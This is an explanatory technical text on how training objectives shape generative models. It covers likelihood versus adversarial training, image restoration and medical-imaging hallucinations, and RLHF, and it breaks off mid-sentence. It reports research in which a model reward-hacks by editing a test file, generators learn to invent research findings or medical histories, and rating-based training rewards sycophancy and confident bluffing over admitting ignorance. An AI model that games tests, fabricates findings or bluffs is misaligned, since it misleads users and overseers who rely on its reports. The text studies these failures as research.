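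| | Staff | Model with lowest $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q)$ | Model with lowest $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\Vert\, P)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Guten Morgen" | 49.5% | 25% | 97.8% |
| "Buenos días" | 49.5% | 25% | 0.01% |
| Mixed greetings | 1% | 50% | 2.2% |
| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q)$ (nats) | 0 | 0.64 | 3.77 |
| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\Vert\, P)$ (nats) | 0 | 1.61 | 0.68 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
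| Best judge is right | 50% | 74.5% | 74.7% |

Likelihood heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something people write, so the first model covers both greetings and produces "Guten días" as a side effect. The other direction heavily penalises a model for producing something people hardly ever write, so the second model settles on German and almost never greets anyone in Spanish. (It could equally have settled on Spanish.)

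The best judge can tell either model from the staff about equally well, because that judge knows how often both the model and the staff use each greeting. Huszár's judge knows only how often the staff use each one, so half of the first model's greetings look wrong and nearly all of the second model's look fine. His objective therefore measures how plausible single samples look to someone who hasn't studied the generator. That is fairly close to a Turing test, but a discriminator would soon detect the missing Spanish.

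$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$ is hard to use for training because a developer has samples of human text but no formula for $P(x)$, and because it becomes infinite if the model can produce even one output that people never would. Huszár proposes adversarial training as a substitute, since the Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves like something between the two KL divergences. By his formula, the objective behaves like likelihood when the discriminator is given mostly generated samples, and like $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$ when it is given mostly real ones. He didn't investigate whether training would still converge with such unequal proportions.

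### Scheduled sampling

Researchers had already noticed that models trained by likelihood could become incoherent when generating text. During training, such a model always continues real text, but in use it continues its own, and after one odd word it may never recover. Scheduled sampling, which contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition, tries to prepare the model for this by sometimes replacing a word of the preceding text during training with one the model has generated. The model must still predict the original next word.

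Huszár proved that this method is inconsistent, meaning that even a perfectly flexible model with unlimited data wouldn't learn the true distribution. Two-word texts are enough to show why. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of keeping the real first word. When training keeps it, the best prediction for the second word is $P(x_2 \mid x_1)$, as usual. When training replaces it, the new first word has no connection with the real second word, so the best prediction is simply how often each second word occurs overall. If the model's first words have the right frequencies, the lowest loss comes from

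$$Q(x_2 \mid x_1) = \varepsilon\,P(x_2 \mid x_1) + (1 - \varepsilon)\,P(x_2)$$

In the bilingual office, "Morgen" follows "Guten" 99% of the time. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a model trained this way writes "Morgen" after "Guten" only 74.5% of the time, even if it can look at the first word. The method gradually lowers $\varepsilon$ towards zero. At zero, the model ignores the first word and half of its greetings are mixed, as with the simple model trained by likelihood.

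The competition result doesn't contradict the proof, which is about where training would eventually end up. Huszár suspects that it stopped well before then.

### What the judge knows

Huszár's assumption that the judge has learned $P$ is reasonable for greetings, since a native speaker will notice "Guten días", but much less so for facts. In the birthday example, people give the right date 90% of the time and say "I don't know" the other 10%, but hardly any judge will know a stranger's birthday.

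The table compares two generators that don't know the date. One invents a date as often as people give one, and the other always abstains. For the judge who doesn't know the date, $P$ is what that judge expects people to say, with the 90% spread evenly over the year.

| | Invents a date 90% of the time | Always says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q)$, true $P$ | 5.3 | infinite |
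| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\Vert\, P)$, judge doesn't know the date | 0 | 2.3 |
| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\Vert\, P)$, judge knows the date | infinite | 2.3 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, judge doesn't know | 0 | 0.53 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, judge knows | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Best judge is right, without knowing the date | 50% | 95% |
| Best judge is right, knowing the date | 94.9% | 95% |

Likelihood and every measure based on the uninformed judge favour making up an answer. An optimal discriminator in this judge's position would give the honest generator's "I don't know" a 9% chance of being human and any date a 100% chance, so the generator would quickly learn to name dates.

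The informed judge catches both generators about equally often, so they look equally good if we count only its correct verdicts. But a generator trains on the discriminator's scores, which do differ. Against the inventing generator, an informed discriminator gives a wrong date a score of 0 and "I don't know" a score of 50%. Training would then push the generator towards abstaining, although it would still never pass. Huszár's objective would discourage hallucination very strongly if judges knew the true distribution, but it encourages hallucination on any subject where they don't.

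### Adversarial training for text

With images, a small change to a pixel slightly changes the discriminator's score, so training can work backwards from the score to the generator's parameters. Text consists of separate words, and a word such as "Morgen" can't be changed by a small amount. Researchers therefore usually train text generators with reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's score as the reward.

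Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, used this method to train a chatbot on film subtitles, with a discriminator in the role of Turing's interrogator. To explain how they assign rewards to individual words, they imagine someone asking for a name. The person replies "I am John" and the machine replies "I don't know". Proper training, they write, would most likely give "I" a neutral reward and "don't" and "know" negative ones, which would penalize a chatbot for admitting that it has no name.

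One of their samples shows a similar pattern. Asked "how long have you had this falling sickness?", the model trained by likelihood replied that it wasn't a doctor. A simple adversarial version said it didn't know how long, and the version with rewards for individual words replied "A few months, I guess." The last reply sounds most like a line from a film, and it also gives an invented medical history, though a single sample proves little.

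Human judges preferred the adversarial chatbot to an earlier system in 62% of single replies and preferred the earlier system in 18%. The best adversarial version fooled separately trained evaluators only 9.8% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the likelihood model with greedy decoding. Sampling from the likelihood model fooled them 37% of the time, but many of those replies were incoherent, and a classifier had trouble distinguishing them from random human lines. An evaluator that labels replies at random would give any chatbot a perfect score of 50%, so Li and colleagues tested their evaluators on cases with known answers.

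Training on the discriminator's reward alone failed within hours. If the generator got slightly worse, the discriminator could identify all its replies as machine-written, so the generator received low rewards but no examples of good replies to learn from. Li and colleagues fixed this by alternating adversarial updates with ordinary likelihood updates on human replies. They found no clear benefit from using the method for machine translation.

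By 2019, most adversarial text generators started from a likelihood model and changed it only a little, and they did no better than likelihood models. In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) trained one without that starting point, using large batches, a reward for every word and a discriminator regularised to keep it from memorising the data. On Wikipedia sentences, its output was closer in overall meaning to real text than a likelihood model's was, with a distance of 0.045 compared with 0.118 for the likelihood model and 0.036 for real text. But on news text, its perplexity was 154, compared with 42 for the likelihood model. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so the adversarial model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 154 equally likely words. This measure favours the likelihood model, which was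 trained on cross-entropy, but the adversarial model's sentences also had more local errors.

Adversarial and likelihood training ended up performing about equally well. Likelihood training is much easier to use, because each word of real text is a direct target for the model to make more probable, and there is no discriminator to keep in balance with the model. Huszár's objection also matters less as models improve, because the same model minimizes both KL divergences when it can match the data. If a model trained on likelihood still spreads probability too widely, lowering the sampling temperature removes many of the odd outputs without retraining.

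### Discriminators in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training lasted longer in image generation, but diffusion models have replaced it there as the main method. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success of diffusion models to stable training, better coverage of the variety in the data and easier control. Their drawback is that they are slow. The original version took 1,000 steps per image, and later ones still take tens.

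Developers now use discriminators to reduce the number of steps a model needs to generate an image. A fast student model learns from a slow teacher, and a discriminator compares the student's images with real ones or with the teacher's. The method also works for one-step video generation. In *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026), the "real" samples come from a teacher that takes eight steps, so the student learns to be indistinguishable from another generator, including its mistakes. *AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the discriminator's score as a reward, and its four-step model beat the original 40-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on a benchmark of how well images follow detailed prompts. Adversarial losses are also common in medical imaging, where a realistic detail that isn't in the patient could do serious harm.

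Researchers have also begun training language models against discriminators again, this time after pretraining. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model against a discriminator that separated its answers from those of GPT-5-Chat. The model became comparable to GPT-5-Chat on an automatic evaluation of chat answers. *SODA* (2026) points out that it still needed likelihood training first.

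Training can also combine a discriminator's reward for human style with a reward for correctness. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) multiplies the two, so a wrong answer gets no reward however human it looks. On a bug-fixing task, the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and its edits stayed about as small as a programmer's. A model rewarded only for passing the tests tended to rewrite the whole program. With the discriminator's reward alone, the edits were small but accuracy didn't improve. Damani and colleagues infer that the discriminator learned what human fixes look like but not how to tell whether a fix works.

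In another task, the model could cheat by editing the test file. Reinforcement learning on the test result alone led to cheating more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty for departing from the starting model. Adding the discriminator cut this to 1%, although 10% of the example solutions contained the same cheat. The model began to cheat early in training, but the edited test files then probably made its output easy for the discriminator to identify. This mechanism would not protect against a cheat that was common in the examples.

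### When the discriminator can check the answer

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses the discriminator's score as the only reward. The discriminator is a language model that is given a question and a final answer, without the generator's reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer came from the reference set. In the first three tasks, all the reference answers were correct, so training the generator to match them was nearly the same as training it to be correct.

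| Task | Smallest judge | Largest judge | Exact checker as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | 72% | 88% | 86% |
| Chemical formulas | 77% | 82% | 68% |

The judges had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters for multiplication and up to 32 billion for the other tasks. Larger judges gave scores that followed the actual errors more closely, as we would expect from the birthday example if larger judges know more. A judge that can't multiply, for instance, can't tell wrong products from right ones.

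These results don't show that examples alone are enough, because the judge's instructions described the reference answers for multiplication as exact products and stated the rules of the puzzles. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers reached only 0.5% in multiplication, but that model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. On chemical formulas, fine-tuning reached 94% and beat every other method.

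Continually retraining the judge also prevented a kind of mode collapse. Bou and colleagues asked a generator for plausible research abstracts, using biomedical ones as the reference set. When the judge was a fixed copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, the reward rose steadily, and by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. Each abstract might look plausible by itself, and a fixed judge can't learn to penalize the repetition. With a judge that kept training, the abstracts moved to biomedical subjects and stayed varied. Such judges can forget how to detect earlier outputs as they learn to detect new ones, so for their last experiment Bou and colleagues mixed in earlier outputs. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise uses persistent comparisons to steady the reward.

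In that last experiment, the task was to write abstracts of grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only their titles. People who had a biomedical PhD or were studying for one saw a real abstract and a generated one, and tried to tell which was generated.

| Generator | How often the experts chose wrongly |
|---|---|
| Trained against the judge | 55% |
| Same model before that training | 44% |
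| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% |

The 55% has a margin of error of 9 points, so the experts did no better than guessing. Five language models acting as judges did better, choosing wrongly 35% of the time.

During training, the generator increasingly supported its hypotheses with invented preliminary findings. In one abstract, for a kidney treatment, it wrote that "our preliminary studies demonstrated" a greater benefit in mice than a named rival drug provided. Real applicants usually have findings to report, so an abstract without any would stand out, and the experts had no way to check invented ones. Invention was part of the task in this experiment, because the prompt asked for a plausible abstract, but a model trained with the same reward to help with real applications would learn the same habit. Bou and colleagues propose giving both the generator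 and the judge actual research results, so that the judge could check the findings against them.

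## Restoring and converting images

A program that restores a damaged photograph has a record of the facts, unlike the writer of invented grant abstracts. Its output should look like a real photograph and fit what the camera recorded. But blur, noise and missing pixels destroy information, so many originals could have produced the same damaged picture, and the program has to choose among them.

Engineers call image restoration an inverse problem. An original image $x$ goes through a process $A$, such as blurring or an incomplete scan, and picks up noise $n$, which leaves the measurement $y = A(x) + n$. The task is to recover $x$ from $y$.

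### Why the average is blurry

Suppose a handwritten digit is so blurred that it could be a 3 or an 8, and 60% of the digits that blur into this picture are 8s. The two differ only in the strokes that close the left side. Give those strokes a darkness of 1 in an 8 and 0 in a 3. If a program draws them with darkness $c$, its average squared error is

$$0.6(1 - c)^2 + 0.4c^2$$

The expected squared error is lowest at $c = 0.6$, so a program trained on squared error draws grey strokes, although the real digits are black on white. In general, averaging the possible originals, weighted by their probabilities, gives the lowest expected error. If a hair could lie in any of twenty positions, the average is a faint smear across all twenty.

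The table compares this with two other programs. The judge sees either a real digit that blurs into this picture or the program's drawing.

| What the program draws | Average squared error | Right digit | Best judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey strokes | 0.24 | Never | 100% |
| Always an 8 | 0.40 | 60% | 70% |
| An 8 60% of the time, otherwise a 3 | 0.48 | 52% | 50% |

The program that draws grey strokes has the lowest squared error, the one that always draws an 8 gets the most digits right, and the one that draws 3s as often as they really occur does best on the indistinguishability target.

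A discriminator can easily detect grey strokes, so training against one pushes the program towards crisp digits. A network with no random input always gives the same output for the same picture, so it produces either a crisp 8 or a crisp 3 every time. Even the 8, the better choice, is wrong 40% of the time. Unlike grey strokes, a crisp 8 gives the viewer no sign that the digit might have been a 3.

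### Sampling plausible originals

To draw 3s and 8s in the right proportions, a program needs the probability of each original given the measurement, which is called the posterior distribution. Bayes' rule gives it as

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\, p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor is how common such an image is, and the second is how likely it would be to produce this measurement.

A diffusion model can learn the first factor from examples. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the way many restoration methods use such a model. At each step from noise to image, one update makes the unfinished image look more like a real one, and another makes it fit the measurement better. Starting again from different noise gives a different plausible original.

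False details come from the realism update. The measurement update can correct them only where the measurement contains information about them. In one example, a standard sampler added part of a pair of glasses to a blurred face while sharpening it.

### The perception-distortion trade-off

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) studied the conflict between accuracy and realism mathematically. Distortion is the average error between the restored image $\hat{X}$ and the true image $X$, by any chosen measure $\Delta$. Perceptual quality is how close the distribution of restored images is to that of real images, regardless of whether each restored image matches its original. A program that ignored its input and returned random real photographs would have perfect perceptual quality but very high distortion.

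They define the best realism that any program can achieve if its distortion is at most $D$:

$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat{X} \mid Y}} d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat{X})] \le D$$

Here $d$ is a distance between distributions, so a lower $P$ means the restorations are more realistic. If $d$ is total variation, $P$ determines how often the best possible judge can tell restorations from real pictures.

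Blau and Michaeli prove that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows, and that the curve is convex for most common distances. The first part follows from the definition, since a developer who tolerates larger errors has more programs to choose from. The second part holds because, if a coin toss decides which of two programs restores each picture, the distortion is the average of the two programs' distortions, and the distance from real images is at most the average of their distances. Convexity makes the trade-off steepest at the ends, so a program already close to the lowest possible error has to give up a lot of realism to become slightly more accurate.

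A curve that never rises could still be flat, so this theorem alone doesn't show that accuracy and realism conflict. In some cases they don't. If a signal is equally likely to be −1 or 1 and the measurement adds noise, choosing the likelier value makes the fewest mistakes and also returns each value half the time. But if the signal is occasionally 0, the same rule may never return 0. Another theorem shows that unless the measurement determines the original, an arbitrarily small change in the data can spoil the realism of any program that uniquely minimises an error measure. Engineers had been looking for an error measure that would reward realism automatically, but because of this result they are unlikely to find one that works across many tasks.

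Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold, using six measures of error. By any of these measures, no program had both the lowest error and the most natural-looking results. Among the best programs, those with less error looked less natural, but weaker programs could still improve in both respects. The trade-off tended to be milder for measures based on what a picture shows rather than on the value of each pixel.

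Perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible squared error, because sampling from the posterior always achieves it at exactly twice that error. In the digit example, the two errors are 0.48 and 0.24. A developer who wants a balance between low error and realism can train a generator on the distortion plus $\lambda$ times an adversarial loss. When Blau and Michaeli did this with noisy handwritten digits, raising $\lambda$ gradually changed the output from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate.

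### What perfect realism costs

Twice the lowest error is only an upper limit. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact curve for squared error, using the Wasserstein-2 distance to measure realism. To compute this distance, find the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other by moving its values, and take the root mean square of the moves. The lowest error possible at a distance of at most $P$ from real images is

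$$D(P) = D^* + \bigl[\max(P^* - P,\ 0)\bigr]^2$$

$D^*$ is the lowest error that any program can achieve, and $P^*$ is the distance between the restorations with that error and real images.

The formula holds because the squared error of any restoration is the unavoidable error $D^*$ plus the average squared distance from the least-error restoration. That restoration is $P^*$ away from the real distribution. To get within $P$, the output has to move by at least $P^* - P$, which adds at least $(P^* - P)^2$ to the error.

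Take a signal that is a single number, normally distributed with variance 1, and add independent normal noise, also with variance 1, to get the measurement $Y$. The least-error estimate is $Y/2$, with an error of 0.5. These estimates have a variance of only 0.5, so they cluster too closely around zero to pass for real signals. For two normal distributions with the same mean, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the difference between their standard deviations, so

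$$P^* = 1 - \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.293, \qquad D(0) = 0.5 + 0.293^2 \approx 0.586$$

| Estimate | Result when $Y = 2$ | Squared error | Best judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least error, $0.5Y$ | 1.00 | 0.5 | 58% |
| Halfway, $0.604Y$ | 1.21 | 0.521 | 54% |
| Best with perfect realism, $0.707Y$ | 1.41 | 0.586 | 50% |
| A sample from the posterior | Random, averaging 1 | 1.0 | 50% |
| A random signal, ignoring $Y$ | Random, averaging 0 | 2.0 | 50% |

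The best realistic estimate restores the missing variance by making every least-error estimate 41% larger, so a measurement of 2 gives 1.41 instead of 1. Sampling restores the variance by adding randomness, which increases the error much more. Its error of 1.0 is no better than the error from answering 0 every time without looking at the measurement.

Freirich and colleagues conclude that sampling is often not the best way to achieve realism if squared error matters. In the typical case they analyse, sampling is best when the measurement reveals some parts of the signal perfectly and nothing about the rest. The blurred digit is such a case, because the picture determines everything except the missing strokes, so perfect realism there requires the full doubling of squared error. They consider such cases unlikely in practice.

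They also prove that a weighted average of the least-error output and the best realistic output is optimal for every level of realism in between. The halfway row in the table is the average of the estimates above and below it. Newer methods build this choice into a single model. In *Flow Map Denoisers*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) describe a model with a setting that moves its output from blurry and accurate to sharp and less faithful. They prove that it follows the optimal curve for simple normal distributions and find similar behaviour on photographs of faces. *Flow Straight to Reality* (2026) describes other methods that first compute the least-error image and then learn to move it towards realistic ones.

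A similar conflict appears when a diffusion model generates a picture to match a description or another condition. Developers can make the model follow the condition more closely by raising a setting called guidance. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) shows that following the condition more closely makes the pictures less natural by at least a minimum amount, whichever sampling method the developer uses.

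### Adding and removing tumours

In all of these calculations, the "real" images come from the same population as the pictures that need restoring. If the real images come from a different population, matching them can change what a picture shows.

*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) demonstrated this with brain scans. The researchers trained models to convert Flair MRI scans into T1 scans, which show the same tissue differently. They used 1,700 image slices from a synthetic dataset, half with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They varied the share of T1 training images with tumours across 11 levels, from 0% to 100%, and trained three models at each level.

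| Model | What training rewards | Effect of changing the tumour share |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | Fooling a discriminator, and being able to convert the result back into the Flair scan | Added or removed tumours to match the T1 images |
| CondGAN | Fooling a discriminator that also sees the Flair scan | Fairly stable diagnoses, but varying pixel errors |
| L1 | A small absolute error at each pixel | Little change, except for high error on tumours when training contained none |

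CycleGAN trained on unpaired images, so its T1 images could come from different patients than its Flair scans. Half of the Flair scans always contained tumours. If 80% of the T1 images contain tumours, a generator converting Flair to T1 can match that share only by adding tumours to at least 30 of every 50 healthy scans. If no T1 images contain tumours, it has to erase every tumour. CycleGAN also requires that the result can be converted back, but this doesn't prevent these changes, because the generator can encode the information needed to reverse them elsewhere in the image.

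The L1 model has no discriminator and predicts each pixel from the area around it. It could convert healthy scans even when every training slice contained a tumour, because those slices also contained healthy tissue. But it failed on tumours when its training data contained none. Removing the realism loss therefore doesn't protect patients whose disease is missing from the training data.

Cohen and colleagues call their opening demonstration, in which one model removes cancer from images and another adds it, a caricature. In place of a doctor, they used a classifier that was only 80% accurate, so small changes in its diagnoses mean little. CycleGAN was trained on unpaired data, unlike the other two models, so its dramatic results aren't due to the loss alone. Comparing CondGAN with L1 is fairer because both were trained on the same pairs, and in that comparison the realism loss did less damage.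 The researchers advise against letting doctors interpret converted images directly, but they don't object to using the images as extra training data for other models.

### Realism and uncertainty

Even with the right training images, realism can make errors less predictable. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) uses entropy power to measure uncertainty. Entropy power is a measure of spread that equals the variance for a single normally distributed number. A restoration problem's inherent uncertainty is the entropy power of the original image once the measurement is known. The paper proves that with perfect realism, the uncertainty of the restoration error is at least twice the inherent uncertainty.

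They define realism more strictly than Blau and Michaeli do. For each measurement, the restorations must have the same distribution as the possible originals. A perfectly realistic program therefore returns an independent draw from the same distribution as the true image, and its error is the difference between two independent draws. The entropy power of this difference is at least the sum of the entropy powers of the two draws, which gives the doubling.

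In the one-number example, the inherent uncertainty is 0.5, and a sampler's error has an uncertainty of 1.0. The estimate $0.707Y$ always gives the same answer to the same measurement, so its error has an uncertainty of only 0.5. It is perfectly realistic by Blau and Michaeli's definition but fails the stricter one. The doubling therefore comes from giving varied answers to the same measurement, and an image can look real without it.

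The theorem's link to hallucination is also looser than it might seem. A program that added the same tumour to every scan would do great harm without raising the entropy power, because a constant error has no spread. However, the researchers show examples in which methods that filled in missing parts of pictures more realistically also invented more.

### Details that leave no trace

A stricter approach asks which false details a measurement could ever expose. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, call a restoration consistent if measuring it again would give the actual measurement, to within the noise. Suppose the noise is never larger than $\varepsilon$, and a consistent program adds a false detail $d$ to the true image $x$. The true image and the restoration both fit the measurement to within $\varepsilon$, so

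$$\|A(x + d) - A(x)\| \le 2\varepsilon$$

The program can therefore invent only details that are nearly invisible to the camera or scanner.

Some errors of this kind are unavoidable. If two possible originals fit the same measurement and lie a distance $s$ apart, no single restoration can be closer than $s/2$ to both. Iagaru and colleagues prove that any consistent program whose answers to that measurement are close enough together will get some detail wrong for at least one possible original. Better training can't remove this limit; only a better measurement or a narrower range of possible originals can. The theorem may not apply to a program that gives widely different answers to the same measurement, but its user then has several pictures to choose from.

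Iagaru and colleagues tested whether such details could matter to a patient, using brain MRI data sampled for an eightfold faster scan. They removed from each detail the part that the faster scan would have recorded, then pasted the rest into scans. A pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac near the centre of the brain, still looked realistic and left almost no trace in the data. A standard reconstruction network returned nearly the same picture with or without it, so a patient with such a cyst would get a scan that didn't show it. A mass left a much clearer trace, and no program consistent with the data could have invented it.

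These were simulated scans with a single receiver coil. The original data came from several coils, which record more information, so the cyst might leave a trace in a real scan. But problems also occur in clinical use. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of fast brain scans reconstructed by deep learning, in which image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases but new artefacts appeared in 84.8%. Some could be mistaken for disease, although not every artefact is plausible enough to count as a hallucination.

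In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration divide hallucinations into impactful and benign ones. They point out that whether an error is plausible depends on who is looking, and whether it is impactful depends on the task. They compare two faulty CT images. One, from a scanner with a limited range of angles, has streaks that a radiologist would recognise as faults. The other, from an AI model that enlarged a scan with a quarter of the original resolution, shows two extra loops of bowel and some plaque-like features. These errors are evident only when the image is compared with the full-resolution scan.

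Granstedt and colleagues argue that an AI device could lead to worse outcomes than a conventional one even if it made fewer serious errors, because doctors would catch fewer of them. They give no measurements of how often this happens. They also advise against using generative models to produce CT images from PET scans, because the two scanners measure such different physical properties that the PET scan can't determine the CT image.

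### What the remedies miss

The most direct remedy is to measure the restored image again and compare the result with the original data. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the measurement, from extrinsic ones, which fit it. This check can find only the intrinsic kind. Some networks can change only what the scanner didn't measure, but this also stops them from removing noise from the measured part. Loosening the restriction lets them remove that noise, but they can then contradict the data again.

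Kim and colleagues also trained detectors to find false details without the original image. They trained the detectors on false details they had inserted themselves, because labels from people were too unreliable. When two experts marked hallucinated areas in 50 images, their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Kim and colleagues report that the detectors also work on the errors of real restoration models. In their examples, sharp images with false content got better standard image-quality scores than slightly blurred but correct ones.

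Jin and colleagues instead changed the realism update, the step that introduces false details. Their method shifts the unfinished image slightly, works out which way the update would move it from there, and applies that movement to the unshifted image. They tested it on photographs of faces with a large square missing. The method still has to guess what was in the square, but people preferred its results to the standard method's in 91.9% of the comparisons that produced a winner when they could not see the original, and in 91.1% when they could. On blurred photographs of other subjects, most comparisons were ties.

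Users who see several samples can tell that more than one original is possible, which they can't tell from a single crisp image. In *Conditional Diffusion Posterior Alignment for Sparse-View CT Reconstruction* (2026), the spread of samples strongly predicted the actual error in scans of walnuts made from only 20 X-ray views. But a few samples can easily miss a rare possibility. If a tumour appears in 5% of the plausible originals, there is a 60% chance that ten samples will all omit it, and it takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Samples can also agree because the model is wrong, since a model trained without any examples of tumours may produce a hundred healthy scans.

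An uncertainty map shows how far off each pixel might be. *QUTCC* (2025) gives an MRI example in which two methods invented the same sort of feature, and both of their maps showed high uncertainty there. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) compared two kinds of map for scans with a quarter of the usual data, and only one of them resembled the pattern of actual errors. Even a good map treats pixels one at a time, so it may show that a region is doubtful without showing that the alternative is a tumour. Iagaru and colleagues warn that maps made from a model's samples can also mark a hallucination as certain if the model is unreliable.

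*Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee. It builds a set of images that contains the true one with a chosen probability, provided the model of the scanner and its noise is correct. It flags any diffusion sample outside the set as a hallucination, and the samples inside were closer to the true image than those outside. But a sample with a false detail can still fall inside the set if it fits the measurement.

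A better measurement helps with all of these problems but requires a longer scan or more radiation. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a review, concludes that the risk of hallucination rises as the scanner collects less data. Another review, *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that AI reconstruction can preserve or improve the detection of faint lesions at moderately reduced radiation doses. At very low doses, small lesions may fade even when measures of noise look good, so the review recommends testing whether doctors can still find them.

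### When realism is the right choice

Tests with doctors also show that sharper images can be more useful. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, three readers looked for tumours that had spread to the brain. With a sharper reconstruction, their average detection score, which accounts for their confidence, rose from 0.797 to 0.842. All three also reported fewer false lesions, down from 95 to 72, 166 to 133 and 71 to 39. In *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images*, the score for finding tiny brain bleeds rose from 0.645 to 0.690.

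Neither study found a significant change in the share of real lesions that readers detected. Both count against the assumption that making a medical image sharper must fill it with false findings. But each compared one deep-learning method with another, so they don't show how either method compares with a conventional scan. They also don't show that a realism loss caused the improvement.

Realism is the right target when any plausible version of a detail will do. A film studio restoring old footage can invent the texture of a brick wall, because viewers would notice a smear but don't need the exact position of each brick. A game can do the same when it enlarges its images. A developer who needs varied images to train another model may also want many plausible invented scenes, as long as the labels still fit them.

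The same photograph can call for both targets. Someone restoring a wedding picture will probably want crisp grass, even if every blade is invented. An investigator trying to read the number plate of a car behind the couple needs the original blur, because a single crisp number could send the police to the wrong address. If possible, the investigator also needs a list of the plates that fit the blur, with the probability of each.

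## Training on human ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), chatbot developers reward a generator according to a prediction of what a rater will prefer. Its output no longer has to resemble human text, but it has to seem good to the rater. That judgment depends on what the rater wants the output for. For example, someone restoring a wedding picture and an investigator trying to read a number plate would rate the same restored photograph very differently.

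### From comparisons to a reward

A rater sees a prompt $x$ with two answers, $y$ and $y'$, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number $r$, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the two numbers into the probability that a rater prefers $y$:

$$\Pr(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, so its loss is a cross-entropy on choices instead of words. If raters pick $y$ three times out of four, the best-fitting difference is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

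The generator $Q$ then trains to maximise its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from $Q_0$, the model as it was before this stage:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q_0)$$

A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. (Many papers use $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty itself, which is the reverse.) Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution:

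$$Q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{Q_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of $Q^*$, the objective is $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q^*)$, which is largest when $Q = Q^*$.

The two formulas combine neatly. If a share $w$ of raters prefers $y$ to $y'$ and the reward model fits them exactly, then

$$\frac{Q^*(y)}{Q^*(y')} = \frac{Q_0(y)}{Q_0(y')} \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{\beta}$$

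When asked why bulls charge at the cape, a model that imitated the text gave the wrong answer, "colour", 70% of the time. If 75% of raters prefer "movement" and $\beta = 5$, training on their ratings makes the model answer "movement" 99% of the time. But if the raters know no more than the writers did, and 70% prefer "colour", the model answers "colour" 99% of the time. Training on ratings can therefore correct the majority of writers' mistake or make it more frequent, and in both cases the model loses the 70–30 split that would make it resemble the writers.

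### How bluffing can earn more than honesty

Now suppose that a model has a chance $p$ of answering a question correctly, and raters compare its confident answer with "I don't know". They always prefer an answer that seems right, and they miss 40% of confident errors. They also mark down abstentions. Even when they spot the error, they prefer the wrong answer a fifth of the time because "I don't know" seems so unhelpful. The confident answer therefore wins this share of comparisons:

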